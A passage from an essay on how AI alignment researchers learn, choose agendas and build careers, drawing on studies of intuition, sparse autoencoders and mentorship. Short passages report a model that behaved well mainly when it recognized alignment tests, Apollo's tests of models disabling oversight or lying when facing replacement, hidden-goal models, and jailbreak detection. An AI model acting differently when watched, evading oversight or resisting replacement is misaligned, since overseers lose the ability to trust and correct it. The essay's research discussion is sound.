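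Even then, the winners would have received a stipend, compute, housing and the company of other fellows as well as a mentor. To isolate the mentor's contribution, MATS would need a third group that received everything except a mentor.

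## Does fast feedback measure progress on alignment?

Researchers can run quick experiments, such as making GPT-2 sound happier, to learn whether a method works, but they may learn very little about whether their work makes advanced AI safer. A whole community could improve for years by its own measures without getting closer to its goal.

### When practice produces good intuition

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, give two conditions for developing sound intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people need plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where expert judgment fails and Klein had studied firefighters whose judgment works.

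One of their examples is nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could spot infants developing dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how they knew, but infected infants show early signs, and the nurses had seen enough sick infants to learn them. Stock traders also get quick and clear feedback, but it can do little to teach them to predict a share's future price from public information, because the current price already reflects that information.

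People can't tell from their own confidence whether they have met these conditions. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) adds that people must learn in conditions like those in which they will use the lesson. A learning environment is kind if what people observe while learning matches what they face later, apart from random error, and wicked if the two differ systematically. For example, an early 20th-century doctor in New York became known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting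 them himself, and every prediction that came true made him more confident.

Hogarth and colleagues' main example is a manager who hires people with high test scores and never sees how the low scorers would have performed. If the manager also gives the new employees excellent mentors, they will do well partly for that reason, and the test will look better than it is. A senior alignment researcher could overrate an agenda in the same way. If they give their best fellows and most of their attention to projects on it, many of those projects will succeed, and the researcher will rarely see what the rejected projects could have achieved.

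### Which kinds of taste can researchers learn?

Tactical taste meets both conditions fairly well. An interpretability researcher sees the same bugs, missing baselines and lucky examples many times, and can often find out within days which one explains a strange result.

Strategic taste includes judgments that get very different amounts of feedback. A researcher who finishes three projects a year will learn within ten years whether about 30 directions led to a publishable result, but not whether any of them helped align an AI system more capable than people.

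Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for having real skill at some parts of a job and not others, which they think is normal. Financial analysts, for example, may get good feedback on their short-term judgments but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. Success with short-term judgments can make them overconfident about long-term ones, and neither they nor observers can easily see where the skill stops. An interpretability mentor is in much the same position, which is another reason to trust the mentor more about experiments than about the importance of the agenda.

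It isn't clear whether better feedback would fix this. In a long study of political forecasting, experienced experts did no better than people who read newspapers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that history is too complex for anyone to predict that far ahead. If the effect of today's research on future AI is equally unpredictable, nobody will develop good intuitions about it. But alignment may be more like medicine, where a patient's final outcome can take years to appear but doctors find earlier signs that correlate with it. Alignment researchers would then need measures they can check now that correlate with what they want later. Interpretability researchers spent much of 2024 on a method whose usual measures turned out to be poor.

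### Why sparse autoencoders suited beginners

A language model's activations at each layer are a list of several thousand numbers. Most of these numbers have no clear meaning on their own, because the model spreads each concept across many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate neural network trained to split the activations into interpretable parts.

1. Researchers record the model's activations, *x*, on a large amount of text.
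2. The SAE turns *x* into a much longer list, nearly all of it zeros. The entries are called latents, and one of DeepMind's SAEs has about 131,000 of them.
3. The SAE uses the few latents that aren't zero to build a copy of the original activations, *x̂*.
4. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of nonzero latents)

The squared difference penalizes a bad copy, and λ sets the penalty for using many latents. Researchers hope these penalties will lead the SAE to give each latent one concept, so that they can tell what the model is representing. For example, DeepMind found one latent that seemed to respond to question marks.

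This subject suited beginners well. Someone could change the penalty, train a new SAE, and see whether the copy had improved for the same number of latents. DeepMind had released a set of trained SAEs, GemmaScope, and a website called Neuronpedia let people look up what individual latents responded to. A newcomer could get a better score and write it up as a finding without having a view on how to align advanced AI.

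Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours described interpretability as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and SAEs became one of its most popular subjects. Researchers produced Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, among other versions. Nanda called three types of incremental paper a fad: small improvements to the design, first demonstrations that an SAE could be applied to something, and papers that tried SAEs on a chosen task to see what they would do. He thought such papers had made sense while SAEs might still transform interpretability and researchers were learning something from each paper.

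The scores were quick to compute but hard to interpret. A perfect copy of the activations would be impressive, but nobody could say how much it helped to make a bad copy slightly better. Researchers also had language models write an explanation of each latent and use it to predict when the latent would be active. The average accuracy over all latents can be badly misleading. Suppose 127,000 of an SAE's 131,000 latents each respond to one particular pair of words, and the other 4,000 carry everything else in an unreadable form. About 97% of the latents would be easy to explain, so the SAE would get a high average while revealing almost nothing about how the model works.

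### What happened when researchers tested usefulness

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs helped with a practical task. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals later, SAEs should already let researchers do something that other methods didn't.

The task was to detect harmful requests to a chat model, even when a user had disguised them with a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around the model's safety training. The team fitted its detectors to 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors hadn't seen. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

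The team expected SAEs to do well on the unfamiliar prompts because a detector that used a few readable concepts, such as violence or danger, seemed less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the training data. They compared this detector with a linear probe, which learns a weight for each activation from labeled examples and adds up the weighted activations. Linear probes take little compute and are much simpler than SAEs.

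On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe would rate a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors that used a single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training prompts. Detectors with about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

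The team also fitted linear probes to the SAEs' copies of the activations, to see whether the copies had lost useful information. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than a probe on the original activations.

| Prompts | GemmaScope SAE | SAE with extra chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| Unfamiliar prompts and jailbreaks | 0.048 | 0.039 |

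For the GemmaScope SAE, the drop was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on new prompts of a familiar kind. A researcher who had tested only the familiar kind would have concluded that the copy was nearly perfect and that the extra chat training made the SAE slightly worse, even though the training improved it on the prompts that mattered most.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. The team had used an SAE latent for question marks to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions, and they corrected this before the final test. The linear probe therefore benefited from a correction that the SAE had made possible. The task may also have been a poor choice, because harmful intent might not reduce to a few simple concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE could do worse than a linear probe. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their result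 alone wouldn't have made them change direction.

But other tests of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had also gone badly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with simpler methods on a wide range of datasets and found no consistent advantage. SAEs helped them find errors in datasets, as they had expected, but simple methods achieved similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that they wanted SAEs to win and were fooled several times by promising results that disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline. Their experience shows that a beginner can get quick results from an experiment and still draw the wrong conclusion if the baseline is weak.

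The evidence on steering is more disputed. On AxBench, a set of tests for steering methods, simple baselines did better than SAEs, but a later paper replied that SAEs can beat those baselines.

Evidence from 2026 has not strengthened the case for SAEs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial data from features they had chosen, so they knew what the SAEs should find. The SAEs recovered only 9% of the features. Real models may store concepts differently, so the figure may not apply to them, but it is a bad sign that SAEs missed so much when a right answer existed.

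SAEs still have supporters. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* argues that researchers must find a model's concepts to fully understand it, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. DeepMind's team considers SAEs powerful for finding things nobody thought to look for, but recommends other methods when researchers know what they want to find.

### Did fast feedback help or hurt?

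In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025), Nanda and his DeepMind colleagues largely agree with the critics about what went wrong. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and think they made "significant tactical errors". In the six months after Anthropic's influential paper *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable. They think they would have progressed much faster by testing SAEs on practical tasks instead of trying to make them reconstruct activations more accurately.

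Researchers could have run those tests before 2025, since linear probes already existed and the DeepMind test needed fewer than 9,000 prompts. A newcomer who joined the agenda in 2024 could have had a helpful mentor, good tools and reliable daily feedback, and still spent the whole fellowship improving a score that nobody had shown to matter. An easily measured score is one of many reasons researchers can drift toward tractable problems.

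More encouragingly, the people who had invested in SAEs ran the tests themselves and published results they didn't want. DeepMind's team had built GemmaScope, and two of its members, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, also worked on the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. So the critics who worried about a standard that nobody tests were only partly right here, because researchers did test it, but late.

Fast feedback also helped Smith and colleagues find the mistake. They left out very long jailbreaks so that they could run experiments more quickly. The earlier work went wrong in what the researchers measured, and slower experiments wouldn't have fixed that. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues similarly conclude that making an SAE better at reconstructing a model's activations may not make it more useful.

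Like the correction to RMU, though, these tests concerned only current models. They didn't show that a linear probe would catch a much more capable system trying to hide its intentions.

Researchers could also abandon a method too soon. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid whatever went badly the first time and never find out whether it would have improved. Smith and colleagues admit that it's extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw in SAEs from a fixable one. Matryoshka SAEs made real progress on one known problem with a fairly small change. If everyone had stopped working on SAEs after the first negative results, nobody would have found out how much such changes could help.

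Some of the researchers who published these results were established and had secure positions. A fellow with twelve weeks and a poster to present has more reason than they did to report that a score went up. A newcomer could ask a prospective mentor whether any of their fellows has published a negative result, and what happened to that fellow afterwards.

### What happened to the skills

Nobody appears to have tracked what newcomers who trained on SAEs did next. The best evidence concerns a few senior people. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists eight people as authors on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, six of whom had also signed DeepMind's negative result on SAEs. These six evidently found other work. But they were experienced, and their employer let them change direction together, so a junior researcher with one SAE paper could have had a much harder time.

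The same review estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, the approach that DeepMind's team moved to. These researchers start from a safety problem and use the simplest method that works, whether or not it explains the model's internal computations. So jobs similar to the old ones exist, though the estimate doesn't show how many of these people used to work on SAEs.

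*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* claims that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of bad behavior on the company's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. When interpretability researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of bad behavior rose to about 8%.

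They had made the steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which is nearly the same technique as the beginner's exercise with happy and sad prompts. SAEs did no better. Someone who had spent 2024 training SAEs would already know how to record activations, change them, and check whether the change had unintended effects. Their knowledge of how to choose a sparsity penalty would have been much less useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used this case to explain why his team had changed its approach.

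DeepMind's researchers have an obvious motive to believe that their years of practice weren't wasted. They also say that some of the skills they value, such as forming and testing hypotheses, are not unique to interpretability. A newcomer could have learned those on many other agendas. The evidence suggests that joining a fad isn't a disaster if the newcomer learns general experimental skills, but it doesn't suggest that the fad was the best place to learn them.

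### Testing methods on planted flaws

Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately creating kind environments. In earlier experiments, people answered difficult probability questions accurately after watching a simulation produce many outcomes. Alignment researchers can't simulate the arrival of advanced AI, but they can build a model with a known flaw and test whether a method finds it.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a test in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked other researchers, who didn't know the goal, to work out what it was. SAEs have been useful for finding a hidden goal, even though they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests. This makes sense because someone can only train a probe if they already know what to look for.

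Nanda and his colleagues call such tests proxy tasks. They advise researchers to ask, before choosing one, whether success would make them believe they were closer to the goal. By that standard, making GPT-2 sound happier is a good exercise but a poor proxy task, while finding a hidden goal in a model is a much better one. Other researchers have released models with planted secrets, so a newcomer can use one in a first project and quickly learn whether they found the secret.

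A good test should include some models with no planted flaw, because otherwise a method that always raises an alarm would get a perfect score. It should also include a simple baseline, such as asking the model about its goals. Even then, the results can mislead. Suppose a method catches 80% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half the models in the test are flawed, 89% of alarms will be correct, but that falls to about 7% if only 1% of the models that companies build have such a flaw. A researcher who learned to trust alarms during the tests would then trust them far too much afterwards.

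Planted flaws may also be easier to find than those that arise on their own. A lie detector could do very well on a test by noticing when a model writes that it should lie, but still miss a model that lies without writing this down. Having different teams plant different kinds of flaws would help, but they can only plant flaws that somebody has thought of.

Some people think proxy tasks will crowd out attempts to understand models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that once researchers have a number to improve, they stop caring whether they understand anything. The history of SAEs gives this worry some support. DeepMind's team replies that researchers can test understanding too, for instance by predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The team also accepts research driven by curiosity, but suggests exploring for about two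 weeks and then looking for a proxy task, or moving on if there isn't one.

Two weeks is far too short for someone like tsvibt, who wants newcomers to think about what values are. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that the available proxy tasks are extremely limited in some areas, and usually recommends waiting until more capable models make better tasks possible. Waiting is reasonable if researchers will have time to study those models before anyone depends on them. People who expect only one chance to align a very capable system have much less reason to wait.

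## Do researchers stay locked into their first agenda?

A newcomer who spent 2024 improving sparse autoencoders could still have a useful career if they were able to move to something better later. The middle position, that people should learn on a mentor's agenda first and choose their own problem afterwards, depends on them making this kind of move.

Researchers may spend many years on one agenda because it keeps producing good results, so a long stay doesn't prove lock-in. A list of publications doesn't show whether the evidence favored a change. Studies of scientific careers therefore address the simpler question of whether people who moved away from their mentors did better than people who stayed close.

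### Four causes of lock-in

Some skills, such as tuning a sparse autoencoder, lose their value when a researcher switches agendas. The first months on a new agenda would therefore probably be less productive than a few more months on the old one, even if the new agenda is better in the long run. A researcher who always has a grant application due within six months may never find a good time to switch.

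An interpretability researcher who has done well gets invitations, collaborators and strong references from people who know interpretability. If they switched to a different agenda, others would see them as a beginner again, and the better known they are, the more reputation they stand to lose.

Deference affects what a researcher wants to work on. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Adam Shimi, who ran a training program at the AI safety company, worried that newcomers who learn the field from a mentor absorb "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what kind of problem alignment is. Someone with these assumptions may have the skills and freedom to switch agendas but see no other agenda worth pursuing.

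The last cause of lock-in is employment by the mentor's organization, which is common after some fellowships, including Anthropic's. An employee who is convinced that an agenda is failing may still have to choose between working on it and quitting. But an employer can also make it easier to change agendas, as DeepMind did when its interpretability team moved away from sparse autoencoders together.

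The right remedy depends on the cause. A year's grant for retraining would help someone who stays because of the skills they have already built. It would do little for someone who defers to a mentor, since they would probably spend the year on the mentor's agenda. Most career studies record only topics, coauthors and citations, so they can't distinguish between these causes.

### Do students do better when they leave their mentor's topics?

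Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) report in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* that the students who win the biggest honors tend to work on different topics from their mentors. They followed 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. They looked at who won scientific prizes, who joined the US National Academy of Sciences, and who did both while ranking in the top 25% of their field for citations.

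They mainly compared mentors who later won a prize with other mentors who looked similar on 11 measures, such as citations, number of students and university rank. Students who trained with the future prizewinners before the prize had about twice the odds of winning one themselves as students of the matched mentors. This advantage was slow to appear. For up to about ten years after graduating, the future prizewinners' students averaged 28 citations a year, compared with 37 for the other students.

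Ma and colleagues also found that students whose topics differed more from their mentor's did better on all three measures of success, while students who wrote a larger share of their papers with the mentor did worse.

The size of the coauthorship effect is unclear because the paper's text and table disagree. Going from writing no papers with the mentor to writing all of them with the mentor lowers the log odds of a prize by 1.5 according to the text, and by about 3 according to the table. If a student wrote 30% of their papers with the mentor instead of 10%, their odds of a prize would be about 26% lower using the text's figure and about 45% lower using the table's.

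Neither figure shows that leaving a mentor's topic causes success. The matching made the mentors comparable, but the students chose their own topics, and the strongest students may have been the most willing to leave. The analysis also controls for how often other researchers cite the student. If leaving reduces a student's citations, the analysis compares that student with others who have equally few, so the estimate leaves out part of the harm.

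Computer science is closer to alignment research than any of these fields. In *Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (2022), Rosenfeld and Maksimov examined what happened to graduates who kept publishing with their advisors. Rosenfeld had done so early in his first faculty job, and was surprised when his department chair reprimanded him for it.

They calculated the share of each person's papers that were coauthored with the advisor in each year after graduation, then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar patterns. The table gives averages for each group. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.

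| Papers with the advisor | People, 5 years on | h-index, 5 years on | People, 10 years on | h-index, 10 years on | Citations, 10 years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 1,950 | 24 | 599 | 38 | 4,520 |
| Stopped gradually | 1,155 | 22 | 364 | 36 | 3,682 |
| Continued | 296 | 20 | 30 | 32 | 2,541 |

People who stopped publishing with their advisors almost at once had significantly higher h-indexes and more citations than the others. The difference between those who stopped gradually and those who continued was not statistically significant, and only 30 people were still publishing regularly with their advisors after ten years.

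Rosenfeld and Maksimov conclude that young computer scientists should stop collaborating with their advisors, and "the sooner - the better", but this goes further than their data. Those who stopped at once had already been more independent as students, writing 49% of their papers with their advisor, compared with 69% for those who continued. The study also excludes anyone who published for less than five years after graduating, so it would miss graduates who stopped working with their advisor and quickly failed.

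Coauthorship is also a poor measure of lock-in. Someone can stop writing papers with their advisor but keep working on the advisor's agenda for thirty years, or start a new subject with the advisor's help.

The people who continued had slightly more successful advisors, whose h-indexes were 9 to 10% higher than those of the others' advisors. Rosenfeld and Maksimov speculate that students of successful advisors expect to become the next stars of the same subject, or still want access to the advisor's money and contacts. If the same is true in alignment, newcomers may find it hardest to leave the best-known mentors.

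### How far to move

If leaving does help, a student still has to decide how far to go. In *The independence paradox in scientific careers*, Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 500,000 mentor-student pairs in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. For each pair, they linked two papers if a later paper had cited both, and treated clusters of linked papers as topics. They called a topic primary if the mentor had published more on it than on the mentor's median topic, and secondary otherwise.

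Students had the most citations over their careers if their papers were a moderate distance from their mentor's, rather than very close or very far. The same pattern appeared when the researchers measured distance by comparing the text of the papers.

The students who eventually surpassed their mentors usually began in the mentor's secondary topics and then added topics of their own. Students rarely surpassed a mentor in the mentor's main topics. In chemistry, about 3% of students earned more citations than their mentor in the mentor's primary topics, compared with about 39% in the secondary ones. Part of this gap is automatic, because mentors publish less on their secondary topics and so have fewer citations to exceed. Still, a fellow might do well to ask their mentor about neglected side projects.

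Xing and colleagues also found that, in all three fields, students who shared more collaborators with their mentor had more impact. But in chemistry and neuroscience, students who kept writing papers with their mentor after the first five years had less impact. A researcher may therefore be able to leave a mentor's agenda and keep most of the contacts.

The main weakness is again that the data leave out failures. The analysis of career impact covers only people with careers of at least 30 years, so it excludes anyone who tried to become independent early and then left science. This could make moving away from a mentor look safer than it is.

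### What a change of direction costs

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, found that new research tends to have less impact the further it is from the researcher's past work. They found this penalty across fields, career stages, and levels of productivity and funding. Entrenched expertise, reputation and professional networks seem to explain some of it, which suggests that researchers who change direction lose some of the benefit of the skill and reputation they have built.

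Some of the penalty may come from how the researchers measured it. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a referee of an earlier version thought they should have explored the benefits of pivoting further, and suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards. If readers take longer to recognize research by someone new to a subject, measuring recognition too early will exaggerate the penalty.

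Hill and colleagues found that researchers face a penalty for leaving at every career stage. That alone doesn't show that the penalty is larger for those who leave late, though this seems natural because skill and reputation build up over a career.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examines people who had little reputation to lose, using 171,347 applications to doctoral programs at a large public research university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their previous degree. The researchers measured how far apart the two subjects were by comparing the text of published abstracts, and controlled for grades, test scores and other parts of the application.

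Applicants who made an average-sized change of subject were 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, against a baseline of 15%. This is a small penalty, similar to that for undergraduate grades 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Among enrolled students, those who had changed subject graduated at a 10.7% lower rate at any given time. They had about as many publications and citations as other students, and the study found no reliable sign that they were more likely to do exceptionally well.

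If no student graduates before the end of the fourth year and students then take another 18 months on average, the 10.7% lower graduation rate would add about nine weeks. That would cancel nearly all of the ten weeks that an apprentice who later dropped a harmful framing gained in the trade-off model. Moving from interpretability to control should take less relearning than moving between academic disciplines, but moving to agent foundations could take much longer.

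A contact in the new subject may make switching easier. Xiang and colleagues estimated that the admission penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommender in the field they wanted to join, although this difference was not statistically significant on their main measure. A fellow who wants to change agendas could do a small project with someone who works on the new one and ask them for a reference.

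These losses are compatible with the success of students who left their mentors' topics. A researcher can lose citations on their first few papers in a new subject and still win a prize years later for opening it up. The studies also cover different kinds of move, since a student can leave the mentor's main topic without leaving everything they know. Xing and colleagues' finding about moderate distance fits both results. Together, the studies favor an early move to a nearby subject, but all of them are observational and most leave out people who failed.

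### When the whole field changes

A moderate move may be too cautious when the field is changing. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) studied what machine learning researchers did after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet recognized images so well that much of the field turned to deep learning. They followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published in the top machine learning venues during the previous decade.

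Researchers who stuck to their earlier topics published more papers, but after the shift their papers had less impact. Most researchers changed topics only moderately, even though impact kept rising for those who moved further. Those who had been most successful before the shift, and those in established teams, adapted more slowly. Bao and colleagues argue that this gave lower-status researchers an opening even though the leading figures were still active.

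Bao and colleagues checked whether the popularity of deep learning or the loss of researchers who stopped publishing could explain their results, and concluded that neither could. But their study covers one unusually fast change, and they don't claim the results apply to scientific careers in general.

Something similar could happen in alignment, where many safety methods rely on models writing out their reasoning in ordinary language. If AI companies switched to systems that don't do this, people who had spent years learning to monitor that reasoning would lose much of their advantage. By Bao and colleagues' account, the best known of them might adapt most slowly, and a newcomer with little invested could catch up.

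All of these studies, like Waldinger's, measure success by what other scientists cite or reward, so they are better evidence of how leaving affects a career than of whether it helps solve alignment.

### Have former fellows started new agendas?

According to MATS, about 10% of its alumni have co-founded organizations. The best-known examples include Apollo Research, Timaeus and Simplex. The 10% figure is some evidence against lock-in, because founders no longer have to work on what a mentor's employer wants. But people can also found an organization to continue their mentor's research, and several alumni may have co-founded the same one.

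Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo in 2023, had been a MATS fellow under Evan Hubinger. Hubinger had helped define deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. Apollo became known for testing whether models scheme. In one kind of test, a model with a goal reads that its developers plan to replace it, and researchers check whether it disables their oversight or lies to them. Apollo's work looks more like an extension of an existing agenda than a new one, because it built new tests for a problem that Hubinger already cared about.

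Timaeus, also founded in 2023, studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. Its agenda was new to alignment, but much of the mathematics came from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe had developed years earlier to explain how certain statistical models learn. One co-founder, Jesse Hoogland, is a MATS alumnus. Another, Daniel Murfet, is a mathematician who already worked on the theory.

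Simplex's founders also brought a theory. Before he became a MATS fellow, Paul Riechers had studied computational mechanics, a branch of physics that examines what information about a system's past is needed to predict its future. Adam Shai had been a neuroscientist. In 2024 they and their colleagues trained a small language model on artificial data and found that its activations formed a geometric pattern the theory had predicted. Riechers is arguably still working on his first agenda, though he has moved it from physics to AI.

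Timaeus and Simplex suggest that people can start new agendas after a fellowship, and that existing skill in another subject can help. They are much weaker evidence about the typical fellow. Both are well known partly because they succeeded, and their founders had access to ideas that a 22-year-old with a computer science degree probably wouldn't have. The rest of the 10% may include many organizations that extend existing agendas or do no research at all.

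### Refine's attempt to avoid mentors' assumptions

Shimi designed a program called Refine to produce new agendas directly. It ran at Conjecture for three months in 2022, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. Refine recruited five people to work on conceptual alignment, working out what the problem is and what a solution would look like. Shimi wanted them to build agendas radically different from existing ones, as people like John Wentworth and Paul Christiano had done.

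He thought newcomers who tried this alone got almost no feedback. Even established researchers received few comments on the AI Alignment Forum. Most useful feedback came from asking other researchers in person, but a newcomer usually didn't know any. Without feedback, people found it hard to stay motivated or to tell whether their ideas had anything to do with the central problem.

Programs like MATS solved the feedback problem by giving people mentors, but Shimi thought this steered them toward the mentors' agendas. He compared MATS to an accelerated PhD. Refine instead used a generalist mentor, Shimi himself, who would try to see the merits and flaws of almost any approach.

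Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how people can know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they repeated a cycle:

1. A participant developed an idea.
2. They discussed its assumptions, its interesting parts and its limits with Shimi.
3. If the idea seemed worth extending, the participant worked on the questions the discussion had raised.
4. Otherwise, they wrote up what they had learned and started on something else.

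This gave people a feedback loop without requiring them to join an agenda, though a generalist mentor can be biased too.

He reported the results in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), a few weeks after the program ended. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still building an agenda, one had found an opportunity to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. He scored Refine 0 out of 5 when judging it only on its original aim.

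He still thought the participants had benefited. They had published about 25 posts, and several alignment researchers told him that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. In an exit survey, all five said Refine had been more useful than whatever they would otherwise have done. But people tend to be kind to a program they have just finished, especially when there are only five of them and the organizer knows them all. His low score is more convincing because he had good reason to want a higher one.

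### What went wrong at Refine

Shimi blamed recruitment first. He had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities interested in careful reasoning, so his applicants were alike in many ways. He said the program would never have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist.

He also thought he should have selected more strongly for the traits needed for independent conceptual research. Participants needed to want to start on alignment immediately, cope with the emotional and financial strain, produce their own ideas, and change their minds when they were wrong. Most scored well overall, but all needed to improve on at least one of these. By this standard very few newcomers are ready to start an agenda, which is a reason to learn by working on someone else's first.

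The third problem was the program itself, which Shimi thought should have begun with a broad tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in people's models of alignment. Before the program, he had complained that people wrongly believed newcomers must know all the previous literature. He didn't retract that, but he now considered an overview of the field a necessary first step. Someone could get that overview without joining an agenda, though adding it brings Refine closer to the middle position than its original design was.

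Shimi also came to doubt the aim of training people to invent agendas, because it leaves the hardest question, what to do about alignment, to the people being trained. He already had a plan for working on that question himself, so he decided not to run another cohort. Conjecture therefore never tested whether his improvements would have worked.

Five people are too few to show that the approach fails. If one in ten such people went on to build a radically different agenda, the chance of seeing none among five would be

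0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

A program with a true success rate of 45% would still have no successes among five participants about one time in twenty. A 10% success rate would be excellent, given how few people have ever founded an alignment agenda. Refine also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether the same five people would have done better or worse with specialist mentors.

Shimi may also have judged Refine too soon, since an evaluation a few weeks after a three-month program couldn't have captured agendas that took longer to develop. Two of the five participants started organizations in 2023. Tamsin Leake founded Orthogonal to pursue her own plan for giving an AI system a mathematically defined goal, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel co-founded Timaeus. It isn't clear that Shimi would count either organization as a success, or that Refine deserves the credit, since four of the five participants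 had already thought about alignment a lot.

### Bringing in people from other fields

The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship pairs researchers from other disciplines, such as physics and neuroscience, with mentors who work on alignment. Fellows already know another way of thinking, so they have an alternative to their mentors' assumptions. Mentors can stop fellows from spending months on something irrelevant or already familiar to alignment researchers.

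Shimi thought PIBBSS had brought together a more varied group than Refine but also had trouble with fields far from alignment, like the social sciences. He described its purpose as diversification, which doesn't necessarily mean producing new approaches, so it would be unfair to judge PIBBSS by the target he set for Refine.

Simplex is probably the clearest result so far. Shai and Riechers developed their early research while affiliated with PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence). Riechers was also a MATS fellow for part of that time, so both programs can count Simplex as a success. Neither program appears to have published how many of its fellows went on to start new agendas, and one example can't show which is better at producing them.

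Research on academic supervisors gives some support to mixing mentors. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) examined 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as doctoral students and as postdocs. Their postdoctoral mentors mattered more to their success than their doctoral mentors did. This is encouraging for anyone worried about choosing the wrong first mentor, though the study includes only people who went on to have a second one.

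Having mentors from different intellectual backgrounds also has risks. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, measured the success of more than 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry by how many doctoral students each went on to supervise. Scientists with several supervisors did better than those with one. But those whose supervisors had very different intellectual backgrounds were more likely to supervise many students and also more likely to supervise none.

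Wuestman and colleagues interpret this as a gamble, because combining unrelated expertise often fails but occasionally leads to something really new. A funder that supports twenty fellows from other disciplines can accept nineteen disappointments if the twentieth starts an important agenda, but a newcomer has only one career and may reasonably prefer better odds of a modest success.

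## What the experience is worth to employers as AI does more of the research

The most detailed account of what alignment employers look for comes from MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship. In late 2025 it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly about technical work.

The account synthesizes one interviewer's impressions and rarely gives the number of people who held a view. MATS also has a stake in the findings, because it trains the people these employers hire, and the write-up ends with a request for donations. But some of the interviewees' comments are unflattering to three-month fellowships, so MATS doesn't seem to have reported only the favorable ones.

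### Why a reference can outweigh a paper

The interviewees' main complaint was a shortage of senior people who can supervise. An organization may have the money for another junior researcher, but each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. Organizations therefore try to hire people who need very little supervision.

An application doesn't show this well, and a bad hire uses up scarce supervision. So employers give the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust. According to MATS, these are far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications.

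A recommendation is only useful if the employer knows what the referee's praise means. MATS mentions the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Suppose one applicant in ten can work independently, with little supervision. If a professor warmly recommends 95% of the independent students and 90% of the others, a recommended student has a 10.5% chance of being independent, barely above the original 10%. If an alignment mentor gives top marks to 60% of the independent applicants and 10% of the others, an applicant with top marks has a 40% chance of being independent.

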